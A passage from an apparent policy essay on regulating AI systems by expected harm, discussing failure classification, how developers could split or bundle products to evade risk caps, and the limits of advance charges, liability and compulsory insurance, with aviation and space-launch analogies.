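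The classification of a failure can matter as much as its probability. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX as "major", assuming that pilots would counter it. The function relied on a single sensor. If the failure had been rated catastrophic, the ban on single faults would not have allowed that design. The function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI developer could classify a dangerous failure as minor by assuming that users or monitors will catch it, so the regulator should require tests of that assumption.

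A developer can evade some limits, but not others, by splitting an application into several products. Suppose A's developer divides it into ten products, each with 40 million dollars in benefits and 500 million in potential harm. The ratio of harm to benefit is still 12.5, so every product fails the break-even test. But if the regulator examined only systems with more than 1 billion dollars in potential harm, all ten would escape review. Similarly, a system that adds 3 in a million to the yearly chance of catastrophe could be split into three that each just meet the cap. The regulator should therefore add up the risks of products that share a model or a safeguard.

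A developer can also get around the rule by combining applications. If A's developer bundles it with a harmless product worth 300 million dollars, the bundle has an expected value of 200 million dollars and passes, although the public would be better off with the harmless product alone. The regulator should separately assess each part that the developer could sell on its own.

Limits also go out of date. SpARC says the launch limits reflect those that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago. The FAA later made the rule stricter by requiring operators to count more of the risk to ships without raising the limit. The committee wants the agency to consider higher limits, though most of its recommendations would lighten the burden on operators. None of the five changes ExecutiveGov lists would alter the casualty limits.

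AI figures could go out of date much faster. If the number of attacks doubled in a year, the potential harm from Application A would rise from 5 billion to 10 billion dollars, and its break-even probability would rise from 92% to 96%. A safeguard that is 95% likely to work would pass one year and fail the next without getting any worse.

### Charges and insurance

A regulator could instead let developers decide whether to release their systems, but charge them in advance for the expected harm, which would be 500 million dollars a year for A and 300 million for B. A developer that collected the whole benefit would then release B and abandon A, the same result as under the expected-harm test. Developers would also have a reason to improve their safeguards, since each percentage point of improvement would save A's developer 50 million dollars a year.

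However, developers rarely collect the whole benefit, because users keep some of it. If B's developer earns $250 million of the $400 million benefit, a charge of $300 million would deter it from releasing a system worth approving. The regulator would still need the same estimate of expected harm, and the developer would have the same reason to understate it.

Making developers pay only after harm occurs avoids the need for an official estimate, but it fails if the loss exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose A's developer earns 300 million dollars a year from the system and has 1 billion in assets. A has a 10% chance of causing 5 billion in harm, but the developer can lose only 1 billion, so its expected payment is 100 million instead of 500 million. The developer would release A and expect to gain 200 million, while the public as a whole would lose 100 million on average. Liability would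 deter this developer only if it had more than 3 billion dollars to lose.

Compulsory insurance closes part of this gap. An insurer covering A's full 5 billion dollars would need a premium of at least 500 million dollars a year and would have its own reason to test the safeguard. US launch law sets safety limits and also requires operators to insure against claims from third parties, up to 500 million dollars. The government may pay some claims above the insured amount.

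Insurers can run out of money too. If ten products like A share a safeguard, one flaw could produce claims of 50 billion dollars at once, and nobody could insure a 100 trillion dollar disaster. A regulator could still discourage developers from taking a 1 in a million yearly chance of such a disaster by charging them in advance. But at 100 million dollars a year, the regulator would have to collect the charge for a million years to cover the loss once.
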